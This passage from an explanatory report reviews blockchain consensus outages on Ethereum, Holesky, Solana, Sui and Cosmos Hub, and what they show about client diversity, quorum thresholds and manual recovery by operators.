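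On the second evening, the share of validators voting fell to 30.7%, and in the worst epoch they produced only 13 of 32 blocks. The outage lasted long enough to start the inactivity leak, which applied penalties of about 28 ETH. Offchain Labs list among their lessons that the leak works, but these penalties were far too small to change the balance of votes. Finality returned because the overloaded validators recovered.

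A third program, Lighthouse, kept working because it discarded the old votes. Prysm's developers had chosen to process them so that Prysm could find the right chain if the network split. Offchain Labs concede that Lighthouse's choice was better in this case but argue it would have caused trouble in a real split. Developers therefore face a similar tradeoff even within a single validator's software.

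Prysm failed in a similar way on 4 December 2025, when votes from validators that had probably fallen out of step led it to recompute old states. Validators missed 248 of 1,344 blocks, but participation never fell below 75%, so finality continued. Offchain Labs point out that the same bug in a program with more than a third of the stake would have interrupted finality. A bug in one with more than two thirds could have finalized an invalid chain. A week later, Lighthouse's share may have exceeded 56%, which Offchain Labs call dangerously close to two thirds.

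On 24 February 2025, faulty validators with more than two thirds of the stake voted for an invalid block on Holesky, a public network for testing Ethereum upgrades. After an upgrade that day, three widely used programs had the wrong address for the contract that handles validators' deposits, so they accepted the block. It became justified, which is the last step before a block becomes final.

The developers released a fix quickly, but the damage was hard to undo. Ethereum's software ignores blocks that do not descend from a justified one, so even corrected programs kept returning to the invalid chain. Validators that had voted for that chain also risked slashing if they switched. *Holešky Pectra Incident Post-Mortem* (Beiko and Havel, 2025) reports that on 28 February the developers tried to get operators to disable slashing protection and switch together, but too few took part. Blockworks'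 *Ethereum devs push to save Holesky testnet* put participation during the recovery at 53%, below the 66% required for finality.

Recovery also became harder the longer the outage lasted. Validators normally delete data about competing chains once a block is final. Without finality, the data kept by some Lighthouse nodes grew from about 20 gigabytes to more than a terabyte, and many nodes ran out of memory. Developers added ways to reject the invalid block by hand and to connect only to trusted machines on the correct chain. By 10 March, enough operators had joined that chain for finality to return. But so many validators were due to leave the network by then that the queue would have taken more than a year to clear, so the developers launched a replacement network.

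Most votes on Holesky were wrong, so voting could not have identified the correct chain. Developers found it by tracing the error to the address. Nixo (2025) writes in *Checkpoint* that the mistake was specific to the test networks' settings and would not have occurred on the main network. But any error shared by validators with two thirds of the stake could have the same effect on the main network.

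Solana's outage in February 2024 shows that a little diversity in validator software can make a fault more damaging. Anza's *02-06-24 Solana Mainnet Beta Outage Report* (2024) explains that a certain transaction sent version 1.17 of the software into an endless loop. A leader running that version would have got stuck before sending the transaction to other validators. Version 1.16 did not have the fault, so a leader still running it could distribute a block containing the transaction, which then stopped nearly all the other validators.

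Almost nobody was voting, so the network could not recover by itself. Engineers already knew of the bug from an outage on a test network the week before. They prepared a patch while operators agreed on the last confirmed point in the chain, where the network would restart.

In January 2026, validators on the Sui blockchain computed different results from the same data. According to a report carried by the exchange MEXC, validators with more than a third of the stake supported conflicting versions, so no version could gather enough signatures. Sui's official log, *Consensus outage* (2026), lists the final fix six and a half hours after the first entry. Users could still read the last certified state, and according to Sui, the network neither certified conflicting states nor reversed any certified transaction. The halt preserved safety but sacrificed liveness, as the quorum rule requires.

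### Restarting by hand

People outside the protocol restored normal operation in five of the six cases, and the network recovered without them only in May 2023. Proofs of liveness usually assume that enough participants are correct, and a bug that stops 95% of validators violates that assumption. The protocol then cannot recover on its own, so operators have to agree by other means on which software to run and which history to keep.

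These six cases are useful evidence of which faults occur and how people recover from them, but they became well documented because something went wrong, so they cannot show how often a network fails. None was a deliberate attack. Clement and colleagues showed that attacks can work when experimenters control a client or replica, but neither their tests nor these cases show how likely a real attacker is to gain such control and succeed.

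Blockchain outages are also a poor guide to how advisors would behave, because validators check blocks against fixed rules, whereas human or AI advisors judge whether an act is wise. The operators' behaviour during a recovery is more relevant. On Holesky, where anyone can run a validator, operators took two weeks to coordinate. Sepolia, a test network whose validators need permission to join, had a fault after the same upgrade and recovered much faster. Nixo attributes the faster recovery to Sepolia's smaller group of operators, but its fault was also less severe, so the cause is unclear.

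Operators restarting a halted system must choose between speed and caution. On 28 May 2026, Sui halted because of a bug in how it charged fees. The Defiant's *Sui Restarts After Back-to-Back Mainnet Halts Tied to Software Bug* (2026) reports that the halt lasted close to six hours. To restore the network as soon as possible, Sui's developers released an interim fix that they knew had a small chance of causing another halt. The network halted again the next morning. The interim fix also exposed a separate bug, which caused a third halt, according to The Defiant's *Sui Blames Triple Mainnet Halt on Gas-Charging Bug*.

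The operators of the Cosmos Hub blockchain made the opposite choice on 30 November 2026, when they deliberately stopped the chain after the discovery of a critical security flaw. According to a notice from the validator operator Figment, reproduced in Pingoru's *Figment* (2026), the developers, Cosmos Labs, asked every validator to shut down. Cosmos Labs planned to publish the repaired software only once validators with at least 67% of the voting power had stopped, and to restart the chain eight hours after that. Publishing a repair can reveal the flaw to attackers, which may be why Cosmos Labs wanted most validators offline first.
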